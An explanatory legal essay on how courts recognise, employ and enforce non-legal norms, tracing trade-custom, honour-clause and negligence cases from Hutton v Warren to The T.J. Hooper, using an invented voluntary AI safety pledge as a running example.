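# How courts treat rules that are not law, from trade custom to voluntary AI safety commitments

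## Rules without legal force, and what a court can do with them

A non-legal norm is a rule that people treat as binding although no legislature, court or contract has made it law. Merchants have such rules about how to deal with one another, government ministers have them about when to resign, and engineers write them into technical standards. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published their own safety rules. When somebody breaks a non-legal norm, the people harmed sometimes go to court, and judges have been working out how to treat their arguments for nearly two centuries.

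In an invented example, a company that develops AI models states on its website, "We will not release a model rated high-risk until safeguard S is in place." No law required the company to write this. A year later, the company's own testers rate a new model high-risk, and the company releases it before safeguard S is ready. If somebody sues, what can the judge do?

To decide what a court can do with the sentence, we need some account of what kind of rule it is and what it would mean for a court to enforce it. Without that account, it isn't enough to say that the court can do nothing because the sentence is not law, or that the court should hold the company to the sentence because it is a promise.

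### What makes something a rule

The usual starting point is the distinction between habits and rules that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart drew in "Sovereign and Subject", the fourth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example of a habit was going to the cinema on Saturday nights, and his example of a rule was that men take off their hats in church. The two look alike to an observer who only counts how many people do each, since most of the group does both most of the time. But nobody minds if a regular cinemagoer stays at home one Saturday, whereas a man who keeps his hat on in church can expect criticism.

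Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), explains how Hart distinguished social rules from shared habits. People criticise those who depart from a rule, and the group regards that criticism as legitimate. People can also share a habit without noticing it, but a rule exists only where members of the group see the behaviour as a common standard. For Hart, then, a social rule needs both regular compliance and acceptance that compliance is owed. He called this acceptance "the internal point of view". He declined to say how many people must hold it, and compared the question to how many hairs a man may have and still be bald. A rule can continue to exist even if a minority break it and reject it.

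Shapiro stresses that, for Hart, people can accept a rule without morally approving of it, whether out of long-term self-interest, from tradition, or because they want to do as others do. They must, however, have a settled disposition to follow the rule, to criticise those who do not, and to let others criticise in the same way. An AI company that kept its safety pledge purely because it valued a reputation for caution could therefore count as accepting it, but a company that complied only when it feared punishment could not. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described someone with this second attitude as the "bad man", a person who wants to know about the law only to avoid its penalties.

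Hart developed this account in opposition to earlier theorists, above all John Austin, who had explained legal rules by the sanctions behind them. If Hart was right, a rule can exist even when no court would punish someone for breaking it, as the churchgoers' rule does. His account has had critics, as the title of *Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (2022) suggests, but it is useful to lawyers because witnesses can give evidence about both of its conditions.

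Non-legal norms differ a good deal in who makes them and who is supposed to keep them.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who should follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Custom: what people in a trade usually do, written down or not | Nobody in particular; it grows out of repeated practice | People in the trade |
| Constitutional convention: a rule of political practice that officials regard as binding | Officials, through precedent or agreement | Holders of public office |
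| Industry standard: a written specification or code | A trade or standards body | Firms and professionals in the industry |
| Company policy: an internal rule about how to do the work | The company's management | The company's own staff |
| Public pledge: a published statement of what a company will or will not do | The company | The company itself |

Not everything in the table passes Hart's test. A whole trade may do something only because it saves money, in which case the custom is only a habit. If firms ignore a code published by a standards body, the code has no practice behind it. Policies and pledges may share the same wording but differ in who can complain when they are ignored. An employee who ignores a policy answers to a manager, but it is much less clear to whom a company answers when it ignores its own pledge. The invented commitment is a pledge of this sort, which the company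 wrote and only the company has to keep. Whether real AI pledges amount to social rules depends on what developers do and on how others react when one of them breaks its pledge.

### Recognition, employment and enforcement

The best vocabulary for what judges do with such rules comes from constitutional law. Vermeule's *Conventions in Court* (2015) describes the orthodox position that British and Commonwealth courts may recognise conventions but may not enforce them. Ahmed, Albert and Perry, in *Judging Constitutional Conventions* (2019), think that position is wrong, and they partly object that its defenders rarely say what they mean by "enforce". They distinguish three things a judge can do with a convention. They also note that judges can in principle treat conventions much as they treat any other rule, and they mention the rules of professional, religious and sporting bodies, so the scheme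 extends fairly easily to a company's pledge.

A court recognises a norm by establishing as fact that the norm exists and what it requires. If nobody disputes the norm, the judge can take notice of it; otherwise the judge weighs evidence. In the invented case, a judge would recognise the commitment by finding that the company had published it, had not withdrawn it before the release, and had used "in place" to mean that the safeguard was running, not just planned.

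Employment goes further, because the court uses the fact it has found to apply or interpret a rule of law. The simplest example in Ahmed and colleagues' paper is a British statute that mentions the Prime Minister. Convention, not law, created that office, so a court has to look to convention to understand the statute. Ahmed and colleagues also describe two other uses. If a statute requires a minister to act "reasonably", a judge may ask whether the minister's decision undermined a convention. A judge may also cite a convention as a reason to leave the law as it is, on the ground that ministers are already politically accountable and the courts need not add a legal remedy.

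All three uses could arise in a case about the AI company's pledge. A customer's contract might promise a model that meets the company's "published safety commitments", and the judge would read the pledge to decide what those words cover. A claimant might say that the release was careless and offer the pledge as evidence of what a careful developer does. The company might argue that voluntary commitments already restrain the industry and that the court should hesitate before inventing a new form of liability. This last use shows that employing a norm does not always help the person who complains that somebody broke it.

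Ahmed and colleagues define enforcement in two parts. An act enforces a rule that imposes a duty if it responds to an actual or threatened violation of the rule and prevents the rule from being violated or from being "violated with impunity". Suppose a judge blocks the model's release because it would infringe a rival's patent. The order stops the company from breaking its pledge, but it does not enforce the pledge, because the judge was responding to the threatened patent infringement.

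Enforcement in this sense can happen outside a courtroom. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of judges who reproach a colleague for making a party-political speech, and so informally enforce the convention that judges stay out of party politics. But they focus mainly on enforcement through judgments and findings, and identify four forms of it.

The first way to enforce a rule is to impose a duty. The law enforces speed limits by making drivers pay fines, and it sometimes enforces contracts by ordering people to perform them. A court that enforced conventions this way could order a monarch to appoint as Prime Minister the person who commands the confidence of the House of Commons. The equivalent for the AI company would be an order to withdraw the model until safeguard S was ready.

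Harsh treatment is typically the fallback when somebody ignores a duty. If a speeding driver will not pay, the sheriff may take the money from her wages or impound her car. Harsh treatment also includes fines, criticism and the denial of benefits. Ahmed and colleagues regard it as a remote possibility for conventions. It is easier to imagine for a company, which has money to lose.

Declaration looks the least like enforcement. In England and Wales, a court can declare a government act unlawful without cancelling it or awarding damages. Claimants still seek declarations because the government almost always corrects the illegality. This can count as enforcement, since the government did not get away with the breach. A declaration can even work without legal authority behind it. When a British Prime Minister rules that an act would contravene the Ministerial Code, which sets out the conventions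 that apply to ministers, the ministers treat the matter as settled. But both examples rely on a rule-breaker who is committed to the rule and accepts someone else's judgment of what it requires. A declaration alone might achieve very little against a company that had stopped caring about its pledge.

The remaining form is nullification, where the court holds that the offending act has no legal effect. Judges do this routinely when they quash government decisions. The remedy suits appointments, decisions and statutes, which exist only because the law gives them effect. It suits the release of an AI model poorly, because copies that users had already downloaded would still run even if a judge held the licence void.

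### What a claimant has to prove

To sue over a broken norm, a claimant needs a cause of action, meaning a kind of claim for which the law provides a remedy. Breach of a norm is not a cause of action in itself. Each cause of action requires the claimant to prove different things. For a broken safety pledge, the two most obvious are negligence and breach of contract.

Negligence is the general claim for harm caused by carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, breached it, and thereby caused damage of a kind the law compensates. The duty does not depend on any promise. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that ordinary negligence is the only liability in American tort law, the law of civil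 wrongs, that clearly applies to AI developers at present. However, the duty mainly concerns injury to people and property, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. For example, Ramakrishnan explains that if an AI sales agent malfunctioned through its developer's carelessness and defrauded a consumer, the consumer would have no negligence claim under existing doctrine.

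To establish these elements in the invented case, the claimant must persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have waited for safeguard S. This developer's statement that it would wait does not settle the point. The claimant must also show that S would have prevented her injury. English law further limits liability to harm within the scope of the defendant's duty, as the UK Supreme Court's *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* (2021) illustrates. A doctor carelessly led a woman to believe that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. Her son had haemophilia and, separately, autism. The doctor had to pay the costs of his haemophilia but not of his autism, because her duty concerned only the risk of haemophilia. A developer whose duty concerned one danger might similarly escape liability for an unrelated kind of harm.

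In contract, by contrast, the obligation comes from the parties. Leggatt (2017), in *Blue v. Ashley*, listed what English law requires: the parties must have reached an agreement and intended it to be legally binding, each side must give something in exchange (consideration), and the terms must be certain enough to enforce. The claimant must then prove a breach. The claimant in that case said that the businessman Mike Ashley had offered him £15 million, during a conversation in a pub, if he could get the share price of the retailer Sports Direct above £8. Ashley's side called it banter. The law didn't require the deal to be in writing, so the case depended largely on whether Ashley had meant it. *Commercial Court reaffirms approach to the issue of intention*, by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the test is how a reasonable person would understand the words in their context, not what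 the speaker privately thought. Leggatt gave the example of a party guest who offers a million pounds to anyone who can talk for a minute without hesitating, which few people would take as an offer.

A sentence on a company's website is more serious than party talk, but it is hard to show that it meets most of the requirements on the list. The company addresses it to the world at large and asks for nothing in return. English law does allow a person to accept an offer by doing what it asks, and Leggatt gives the standard example of an offer of £100 for walking from London to York. Reading a safety page is unlikely to count as that kind of acceptance. A paying customer who could show that the pledge formed part of the bargain would have a stronger case, but she would still have to show that a reasonable reader would take it as a legal commitment and that "high-risk" and "in place" had a definite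 enough meaning.

If her contract claim succeeded, the pledge would become law between her and the company. In a negligence claim, it would remain a non-legal norm. The company would owe a duty of care with or without the pledge, and breaking it would be, at most, evidence of carelessness. A newspaper might report either result as a court holding an AI company to its word, but that would be accurate only in the contract case. The same ambiguity appears in much older decisions on trade customs, conventions and industry standards. When a party breaks a rule that is not law and then loses in court, did the court enforce that rule, or did it use the rule as a fact in applying the law? And how closely do voluntary AI commitments resemble the social rules that courts are said not to enforce?

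## Trade customs and agreements binding in honour only: contract cases, 1836 to the 1990s

In a negligence case, a trade custom can be evidence of how much care was reasonable, but in a contract case it can even become one of the terms.

### How a custom becomes a term

The standard example is *Hutton v Warren*, which the English Court of Exchequer decided in 1836. Hutton rented church land at Wroot in Lincolnshire, where local custom gave a departing tenant an allowance for the seed and labour he had put into fields that somebody else would harvest. According to Case Judgments' *Hutton v Warren*, a summary for law students, Hutton had leased the land from the rector in 1811 and stayed on when the rector's son, Warren, took over in 1832. Two years later Warren asked him to leave and refused to pay the allowance because the lease did not provide for it.

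Baron Parke held that Warren had to pay. He reasoned that where everybody knows the customs, people write down only what is particular to their own bargain and leave the rest to custom. A court can therefore presume that they meant to include the custom on any point the document does not cover. Judges had long treated commercial contracts this way, and in 1779 a court had extended the approach to a farm lease. Parke doubted that the extension had been wise, but landlords and tenants had relied on it for so long that he thought it too late to reverse it. The common law also had few rules to put in place of custom, since it hardly regulated how a tenant should farm.

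On this reasoning, Hutton's right came from his lease, and the custom was a fact that showed what the lease included. In the vocabulary of Ahmed and colleagues, the court recognised the custom and then employed it to interpret a contract. In one sense the court also enforced the custom, since Warren had departed from it and lost. But if the lease had said that an outgoing tenant would receive nothing, Hutton would have lost, even though the custom at Wroot would have been just as strong and Warren's breach of it just as plain. A court enforcing the custom for its own sake would have had no reason to let the lease override it.

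Later judges worked out what a party must prove. The High Court of Australia's *Con-Stan Industries of Australia Pty. Ltd. v. Norwich Winterthur Insurance (Australia) Ltd* (1986) collects the conditions from a century of English and Australian cases:

- The custom must be so well known that everyone who makes that kind of contract can reasonably be presumed to have included it. It need not be universal, because otherwise a litigant could defeat any custom by denying it.
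- It must be uniform, and as certain as a written term would be.
- It must be reasonable.
- It must not contradict the express terms. What the parties actually agreed displaces what a court would presume.

A custom that meets these conditions applies even to someone who has never heard of it, which fits a little awkwardly with the theory that customs take effect through the parties' intentions. The High Court of Australia addressed this by reading "presumed intention" to mean only that the custom is so well known that it is reasonable to assume people contracted on the basis of it. Booysen, in *Trade Practices, Contract Doctrine and Consumer Protection*, defends the conditions because they protect people who did not know of the custom. She criticises a banking case, *Tidal Energy v Bank of Scotland*, for recognising a practice without giving that protection enough weight.

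*Con-Stan* shows how demanding the conditions are. Con-Stan had paid the premiums on three insurance policies to its broker, which never passed the money on and then went into liquidation. The insurer asked Con-Stan to pay again. Con-Stan argued that by custom insurers looked only to brokers for their premiums, and the trial judge found that they normally did. But several witnesses remembered insurers pursuing customers after a broker had defaulted, and one manager recalled about a dozen such demands by his company since 1973. A judge in the court below thought that a few exceptions should not matter, since troops can customarily march in step even if one soldier is out of step. The High Court disagreed, and Con-Stan had to pay the premiums again.

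Con-Stan's evidence had another problem besides the number of exceptions. It proved what insurers did, but not that they thought they owed it to anyone. Insurers could collect through brokers every day and still believe that the customer was liable if the broker failed. The High Court of Australia adopted a remark by another lower-court judge that a practice involving no recognition of rights and liabilities is a poor foundation for a contract term. This comes close to Hart's distinction between a habit and a rule.

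A practice that fails the test can still help a court interpret a contract. In the Court of Appeal's *Crema v Cenkos Securities Plc* (2010), the broker Cenkos had engaged Thomas Crema to help find investors for a biodiesel venture. He found them, and the venture received £18 million but refused to pay Cenkos its commission. Cenkos then refused to pay Crema his £882,000 share. Nobody claimed that there was a settled trade custom, but the trial judge accepted expert evidence that sub-brokers in the City of London normally wait until the broker has been paid. The Court of Appeal held that judges may hear such evidence as background. However, neither expert had come across a broker who was never paid, so the practice concerned only the timing of payment when the broker was eventually paid. The court declined to imply a term that would have made Crema share the loss.

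### Price protection in Hawaii

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that American states have enacted, with variations, to govern sales of goods and other commercial dealings. Its drafters wanted to make trade practice easier to rely on. The current text of section 1-303, given in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, defines a "usage of trade" as a practice that people in a place or trade observe so regularly that a party is justified in expecting it in the transaction. The party relying on the usage must prove its existence and scope as facts and give the other side fair warning of the evidence. If the usage appears in a written trade code, the judge interprets the code as a matter of law.

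Once proved, the usage can give meaning to the terms of the agreement and "supplement or qualify" them. The court must read the written terms and the usage as consistent whenever that is reasonable; otherwise, the written terms prevail. Under the section, the way the parties have carried out this contract counts for more than their earlier dealings, which count for more than trade usage.

In *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered how far a usage can "qualify" a written term under an earlier version of the same section. Nanakuli paved roads on the Hawaiian island of Oahu and bought its asphalt from Shell. Their 1969 contract set the price as "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery." During the Arab oil embargo, Shell raised its price from $44 to $76 a ton, effective January 1, 1974, in a letter that reached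 Nanakuli on January 4. Nanakuli asked to pay the old price on 7,200 tons that it needed for work it had already bid for, and Shell refused.

Nanakuli argued that suppliers to pavers on Oahu always gave "price protection", which meant that a supplier raising its price still charged the old price for material the paver had already included in its bids. Pavers needed this because government agencies, which awarded the largest paving contracts, would not let the contract price rise with the cost of materials. Without price protection, a paver could lose a lot of money on work it had won. A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but the Ninth Circuit restored it.

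Shell had some reasonable arguments. Much of the evidence came from companies that sold crushed rock, and Shell sold only asphalt. The Ninth Circuit answered that Shell should have known how Nanakuli's other suppliers behaved, because Oahu had just two asphalt suppliers and two major pavers, and Shell's local representative visited Nanakuli's offices at least weekly and sometimes attended the award of contracts. Shell also admitted that it had held its price for Nanakuli in 1970 and 1971, but called this a concession it was free not to repeat. The court noted that these were the only earlier price rises under the contract. It also pointed to an internal memo from the first of them, in which a Shell official wrote of trying to "bargain" with Nanakuli over when the new price would begin, which suggests that Shell thought it had some obligation to hold the old one.

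Shell's best argument was that price protection contradicted the price stated in the contract. The court answered that a usage may cut down a written term as long as it does not negate it entirely. A usage that let the buyer set the price would negate Shell's posted price, but price protection only made an exception for work already committed when the price went up.

Not every American court has gone this far. In a New York case that Shell cited, a petrol company could end a dealer's franchise on 90 days' notice, and the court refused to use trade usage to add a requirement that the company have a good reason. The Ninth Circuit thought the New York judge had misread the Code. Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, agreed with the result in *Nanakuli* but wrote separately to limit its reach. The Ninth Circuit had also accepted that Shell might have breached its duty to act in good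 faith, which the Code defines for merchants by the trade's standards of fair dealing. Kennedy did not want juries to create specific terms like price protection out of a general idea of good faith, unless there was a well-established custom or some other objective standard of which both parties had clear notice.

The Shell managers who refused the request had not seen the contract until they met Nanakuli to discuss it, and they knew nothing of the practice on Oahu. The opinion quotes a commentator who wrote that when usage fills a silence, "the court is really making a contract for the parties", which is a franker description than Parke's presumptions. Nanakuli still had to show that price protection was part of its agreement or of the good faith that the Code required. It could not have sued Shell merely for behaving worse than other suppliers.

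### Promises that the parties did not mean to be legal

Courts will add unwritten terms to a contract, but English courts have often refused to enforce written promises on the ground that the parties did not intend to create legal relations.

*Balfour v Balfour* (1919) concerned a married couple who had lived in Ceylon, where the husband worked for the government. They came to England on leave, and she stayed behind on medical advice when he went back. He promised to send her £30 a month. The marriage later broke down and she sued for the money. The trial judge held that there was a contract, but the Court of Appeal reversed him. Lord Justice Atkin said that husbands and wives make arrangements about money all the time without expecting to be sued over them. He worried about how many cases would follow if courts enforced these arrangements. More fundamentally, he thought that spouses, not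 courts, should regulate the promises they make to each other.

Atkin did not deny that Mr Balfour ought to have kept his promise, but the court treated it as an ordinary social obligation and declined to make it a legal one. Lawyers describe the result as a presumption that domestic agreements are not meant to be legally binding, which the facts can displace. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), a husband who had left his wife wrote and signed a note agreeing to transfer the house to her once she had paid off the mortgage. She paid it off, and the Court of Appeal held him to the note, because people who are separating bargain at arm's length and no longer rely on affection to ensure that promises are kept.

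In commercial dealings, courts presume instead that the parties meant to be legally bound. In *Edwards v Skyways* (1964), an airline promised redundant pilots an "ex gratia" payment, and later argued that the phrase showed it had not meant to bind itself. Because this was a business agreement, the judge put a heavy burden on the airline to prove this, and it failed. The phrase could simply mean that the airline did not admit to owing anything before it made the promise.

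That burden is heavy, but a party can meet it with a clear enough document. In 1913 Rose and Frank, a New York company, arranged with two English paper manufacturers to sell their carbon-copying tissue paper in North America. One clause stated that the document was not a formal or legal agreement, that no court in either country would have jurisdiction over it, and that it only recorded intentions to which the parties "honourably" pledged themselves. The three companies traded under the arrangement for years. In 1919 the English companies ended it without the notice it required, and refused to deliver paper for which they had already accepted orders.

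*Rose and Frank v Crompton* reached the Court of Appeal in 1923 and then the House of Lords, at that time Britain's highest court, whose decision was reported in 1925. Both courts held that the arrangement had no legal force. Lord Justice Scrutton saw no reason why business people should not rely on one another's honour if they said so clearly. But the House of Lords, unlike the majority of the Court of Appeal, held that the individual orders were ordinary contracts of sale, because the honour clause applied only to the long-term relationship and not to each shipment of paper. The English companies could therefore end the relationship without owing damages, but they were still bound by the orders they had accepted.

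An honour clause can also defeat a claim by someone who had no say in its wording. In *Jones v Vernon's Pools* (1938), a man claimed that he had posted a winning coupon to a football pools company, which denied receiving it. He lost because a condition on the coupon made the arrangement binding in honour only.

An agreement can be binding in honour only even if it does not say so. *Ford v Amalgamated Union of Engineering and Foundry Workers* (1969) concerned collective agreements between the car manufacturer and its unions, which were detailed and commercially important and contained no honour clause. The judge held that they were not contracts, partly because of the general understanding in British industry that collective agreements did not bind in law. The court in *Hutton* had also relied on what everybody in the field understood, but in *Ford* that understanding kept the agreements out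 of court.

### "It is our policy"

*Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining* (1989) raised the different question of whether the company had promised anything at all. Kleinwort Benson, a bank, was arranging a loan facility of up to £10 million for a company that traded tin in London, and asked the trader's parent, Malaysia Mining, for a guarantee. The parent declined and instead provided a "letter of comfort", writing that "it is our policy to ensure" that the subsidiary was always in a position to meet its liabilities to the bank. The bank accepted the letter and charged a slightly higher rate. In 1985 the world tin market collapsed, the subsidiary went into liquidation and the parent refused to pay its debts.

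The trial judge found for the bank. He started from the presumption that the letter was meant to have legal effect, because the transaction was commercial, and the bank had plainly relied on it. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. Lord Justice Ralph Gibson held that the presumption applies only to promises, and that the sentence described the parent's policy on the day of the letter without promising to keep it. Nobody suggested that the description was false. Elsewhere in the letter, the parent had confirmed that it would not reduce its shareholding while the loan was outstanding, so the drafters knew how to write about future conduct. The bank had also asked for a legal commitment during the negotiations and settled for something less. The court concluded that the parent had taken on only a moral responsibility.

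One can object that a letter of comfort stating only what a company's policy *was* on one particular day would have been of very little use to a bank that wanted to be repaid months later. Andrew Rogers, a judge in New South Wales who had also tried *Con-Stan*, declined to follow the English decision later in 1989, in *Banque Brussels Lambert v Australian National Industries*. The company in that case had written that its "practice" was to ensure that an affiliate could pay its debts. Rogers held that this was a binding promise, and criticised the habit of dissecting business letters so finely that serious statements in them were left with no effect.

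On the English reading, a company can truthfully state a policy and change it the next day, which is a problem for anyone who relies on employee handbooks, supplier codes or privacy policies. The invented AI commitment from the start of this account is worded better for the public, since "we will not release" is about future conduct. If the developer had written "it is our policy not to release", a claimant in England would first have to overcome *Kleinwort Benson* and then meet the other requirements for a contract.

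### Rules that traders keep away from tribunals

In all these cases judges had to guess how business people would want a court to treat their informal rules. In the 1990s the American law professor Lisa Bernstein studied what traders do when they run their own tribunals.

Her first study, *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), was about the diamond trade in New York. Dealers made valuable bargains orally, with a handshake and a traditional Yiddish phrase, and took their disputes to arbitrators within their own club. The arbitrators drew freely on trade custom and common sense. A dealer who ignored an award risked his reputation, and with it his ability to trade.

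*Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996) provided evidence against the Code drafters' view that merchants want tribunals to look behind the documents to the customs of the trade. Bernstein examined the arbitration system of the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body whose arbitrators are themselves merchants. She read their written decisions and interviewed people in the industry. She found that the arbitrators applied the written contract and the association's published trade rules literally, turned to custom mainly where neither covered the point, and did not let unwritten practice override an explicit term.

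Bernstein argued that merchants follow two sets of norms. While they hope to keep doing business together, they follow what she called relationship-preserving norms, such as overlooking a late delivery or splitting an unexpected loss. When the relationship has broken down and they are before a tribunal, they want it to apply end-game norms, which are usually the terms they wrote down. Regular leniency therefore does not show that traders think they owe it to each other. It may even depend on their being free to withdraw it, because a seller who knows that a court will treat two favours as a contractual duty has a reason to refuse the second.

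Bernstein followed this with *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy* (1999), which examined attempts by hay, grain, textile and silk trade associations to write down their customs in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The merchants disagreed about what the customs were, including the meaning of basic terms. She concluded that the settled usages on which the Code relies may often not exist, even in close-knit trades.

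The Code has had defenders. Chen (1992), writing before the grain study, argued that the Code in effect makes usage an implied term of every commercial contract, so the law can change with trade practice without waiting for a legislature. Jody Kraus and Steven Walt replied to Bernstein in *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy* (2000). They accepted that courts will sometimes misread a trade's practices, but argued that literal reading also produces errors and makes the parties spend more on spelling everything out. They compared the two approaches by total cost, and argued that Bernstein's evidence did not show that the literal approach cost less. Richard Craswell, in *Do Trade Customs Exist?* (2000), suggested that merchants might share a sense of how to judge particular cases without being able to agree on a rule that captures it.

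The grain merchants are also a slightly unfair test. Their association had written a detailed rulebook and revised it as the trade changed, so much of their custom was already written down, while a paving company on Oahu had no such rulebook. The Code does let parties exclude a usage they dislike, which partly answers Bernstein's worry, but the Ninth Circuit was not persuaded that Shell had done so through the standard clauses in its printed form.

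Her distinction still matters for how a court reads the evidence. Under the Code, a practice need only be regular enough to justify an expectation, and people can reasonably expect a favour that they know they are not owed. The test in *Con-Stan* is stricter, because the trade must treat the practice as a matter of right. On Oahu, Shell could not identify any earlier occasion when a supplier had refused a paver price protection. That made the practice look very well established, but it also meant that nobody had seen how the trade would respond to a refusal. The jury had to decide whether Shell had been keeping an obligation or doing a good customer a favour, and the memo about bargaining was probably more useful on that point than all the evidence of regularity.

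## Common practice as evidence of negligence, 1890 to 1998

The Hawaiian jury had to decide whether suppliers protected pavers' prices out of obligation or goodwill. In a negligence case this distinction matters much less. A practice that people follow only from habit can still show that a precaution is affordable and effective, and that experienced people think it worth taking. Courts have disagreed mainly about how much weight to give such evidence, and in Pennsylvania in 1890 it could decide the case.

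### The "unbending test"

The Bradford railway in Pennsylvania ran on narrow-gauge track but also carried cars built for wider track. Its workers lifted the bodies of these cars onto narrow-gauge trucks, the wheeled frames under a rail car. If a body did not fit, they filled the gap with hardwood blocks and tied them down with telegraph wire. A brakeman died in an accident involving one of these cars, and the claim over his death reached the state's highest court.

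In *Titus v. Bradford* (1890), Justice Mitchell ruled for the railway. He found no evidence that its method was dangerous, since the most any witness said against it was that he "had his doubts". But he added that proof of danger would not have helped the claimant. An employer had to provide reasonably safe equipment, which Mitchell took to mean equipment that was safe by the usages of the business. Ordinary usage was therefore "the unbending test" of negligence. A jury could not call the usual method careless, even if the employer was convinced there was a safer one. Otherwise, Mitchell thought, juries would "dictate the customs or control the business of the community".

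The proof of usage was thin. It consisted of the railway's own practice and that of at least two other narrow-gauge lines, and Mitchell put the burden on the claimant to show that the method was unusual. That evidence would have fallen far short of the test for a contract term in *Con-Stan*, yet here it was a complete defence. (Mitchell also had a separate reason for rejecting the claim, which was that the brakeman had known the risk and accepted it.)

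Thirteen years later, the US Supreme Court heard a case about another brakeman, Behymer. In February 1899, in Big Sandy, Texas, a conductor told him to climb onto some railway cars and release their brakes. Everyone knew that the roofs were icy. The engine pulled the cars onto the main track and stopped abruptly. The jolt knocked Behymer off balance, his trousers caught on a protruding nail, and he fell between the cars. The railway wanted the jury to consider only whether the crew had handled the train in the usual way. The trial judge instead told the jurors to decide whether the crew had acted as a person of ordinary prudence would.

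Oliver Wendell Holmes, by then a Supreme Court justice, approved of the trial judge's instruction. In *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*, Holmes (1903) wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence sets the standard, whether or not people usually meet it. He accepted that freight trains ordinarily bump and jerk and that nobody can usually complain about it. But a crew can stop gently if it needs to, and a jury could reasonably find that it needed to when it knew a man was standing on ice. A custom develops to suit ordinary conditions, so it may be a poor guide when conditions are unusual.

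Holmes called the point one of "the commonplaces of the law" and cited a Supreme Court decision from 1883, seven years before *Titus*. American courts therefore applied both rules for some years before the one Holmes preferred won out.

### The tugs without radios

The best-known American decision on custom is about two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*. On March 7, 1928, they left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges of coal to ports further north. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only port of refuge on the way to New York, around midnight on March 8. The next day they ran into a gale off the New Jersey coast. The last barge in each tow began to leak and sank on March 10, after the tugs had rescued the crews.

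Four other tugs with similar tows had left Virginia on the same afternoon, and all four sheltered behind the breakwater on March 8. Three of their captains explained at the trial that they had heard weather forecasts on the radio. The government broadcast forecasts twice a day from Arlington, and that morning's had mentioned increasing winds from the east and southeast. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* did not hear the forecasts. The *Hooper*'s radio belonged to her captain and hardly ever worked, and the *Montrose*'s captain had a home-made set that was not much better. Both admitted that they would probably have taken shelter if they had heard the forecasts.

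The owners of the lost coal and the owner of the barges sued the tugs' owner. No statute required tugs of this type to carry a radio. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), found nothing in the sky or the barometer that should have sent the tugs into shelter, so the claim against them depended on whether they should have had working radios. A captain who testified for the tugs' owner said that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried one. The sets often belonged to the captains personally, but Coxe found that their use amounted "almost to a universal practice", and he concluded that the tugs' owner had a duty to supply effective ones. He also found the barges unfit for the voyage, because one was overloaded and the other was already leaking when it left, so he split the loss between the tugs' owner and the barges' owner.

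Coxe held the tugs' owner liable for falling below the custom of the trade. The appeal court agreed that the owner was liable but gave a different reason. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) thought it unfair to say that tug owners generally equipped their vessels with radios. Only one company did so, and the rest relied on their crews "so far as they can be said to have relied at all". The owner could therefore argue that it had done what most other owners did.

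Hand answered that this would not be a defence. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A trade may never set its own test, he held, however persuasive its customs, and courts must in the end decide what care requires. A radio cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and gave a tug warnings it could not get any other way. Those warnings were especially important to tugs like these, which could barely manoeuvre with half a mile of loaded barges behind them.

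These remarks went further than the case needed. Hand did not have to overrule a custom, because nobody had shown that the trade had settled on doing without radios. He went on to say that there was "no custom at all", since some tugs had radios and some did not. He held that when some people in a trade think a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack".

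Other scholars think that Hand also got the facts wrong. In *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, the law professor Richard Epstein (1992) traced the history of custom in tort law up to the decision. According to *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016), Epstein reviewed the record and concluded that Hand had misread it, since at least 90 per cent of the tugs on the East Coast had radios. Epstein also accused Hand of taking precedents out of context to produce "a populist manifesto for the tort law". If Epstein is right about the facts, a judge who deferred completely to custom would also have held the tugs' owner liable, so the most famous case against deference did not require a court to depart from custom.

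Part of this disagreement is about which practice to count. Coxe counted tugs with a radio on board, whoever owned it, and Hand counted tug owners who supplied one. Both counts can be accurate for the same fleet. It makes sense to count radios on board if the question is whether careful people thought them useful, but to count owners if the question is what an owner could leave to the crew. The 90 per cent figure was one captain's estimate, but he was testifying for the side it hurt, and the opinions record no evidence that contradicted him.

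### Why overrule a whole trade?

Hand gave a more general account of carelessness fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it, the bargee, was ashore. The court had to decide whether his absence made the barge's owner partly to blame for the loss. Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability that the barge will break away (P) multiplied by the size of the loss if it does (L). He decided that the bargee should have been on board during working hours.

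Precautions rarely remove a risk completely, so economists usually define P as the reduction in the probability of an accident that the precaution brings about. Custom is not part of the formula. It can help a court estimate the variables, but a precaution can pass the test even if nobody takes it.

Suppose that 50 companies each rent out 200 gas heaters. Each year, a heater has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking fumes into the flat upstairs and causing a death or serious injury, which we value at £1 million. An alarm costing £20 a year would prevent four out of five of these accidents, but none of the companies fits one.

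The alarm reduces the annual probability of an accident by 0.8 in 10,000, or 0.00008. Multiplied by £1 million, this is £80 a year for each heater, four times the cost of the alarm. Across all 10,000 heaters, the companies save £200,000 a year by leaving out alarms that would prevent, on average, £800,000 of harm. The injured neighbour loses under Mitchell's test because all 50 companies leave out the alarm, but under Hand's formula all 50 are careless. If the alarm cost £100 a year, the formula would not require it, even though more people would be hurt without it.

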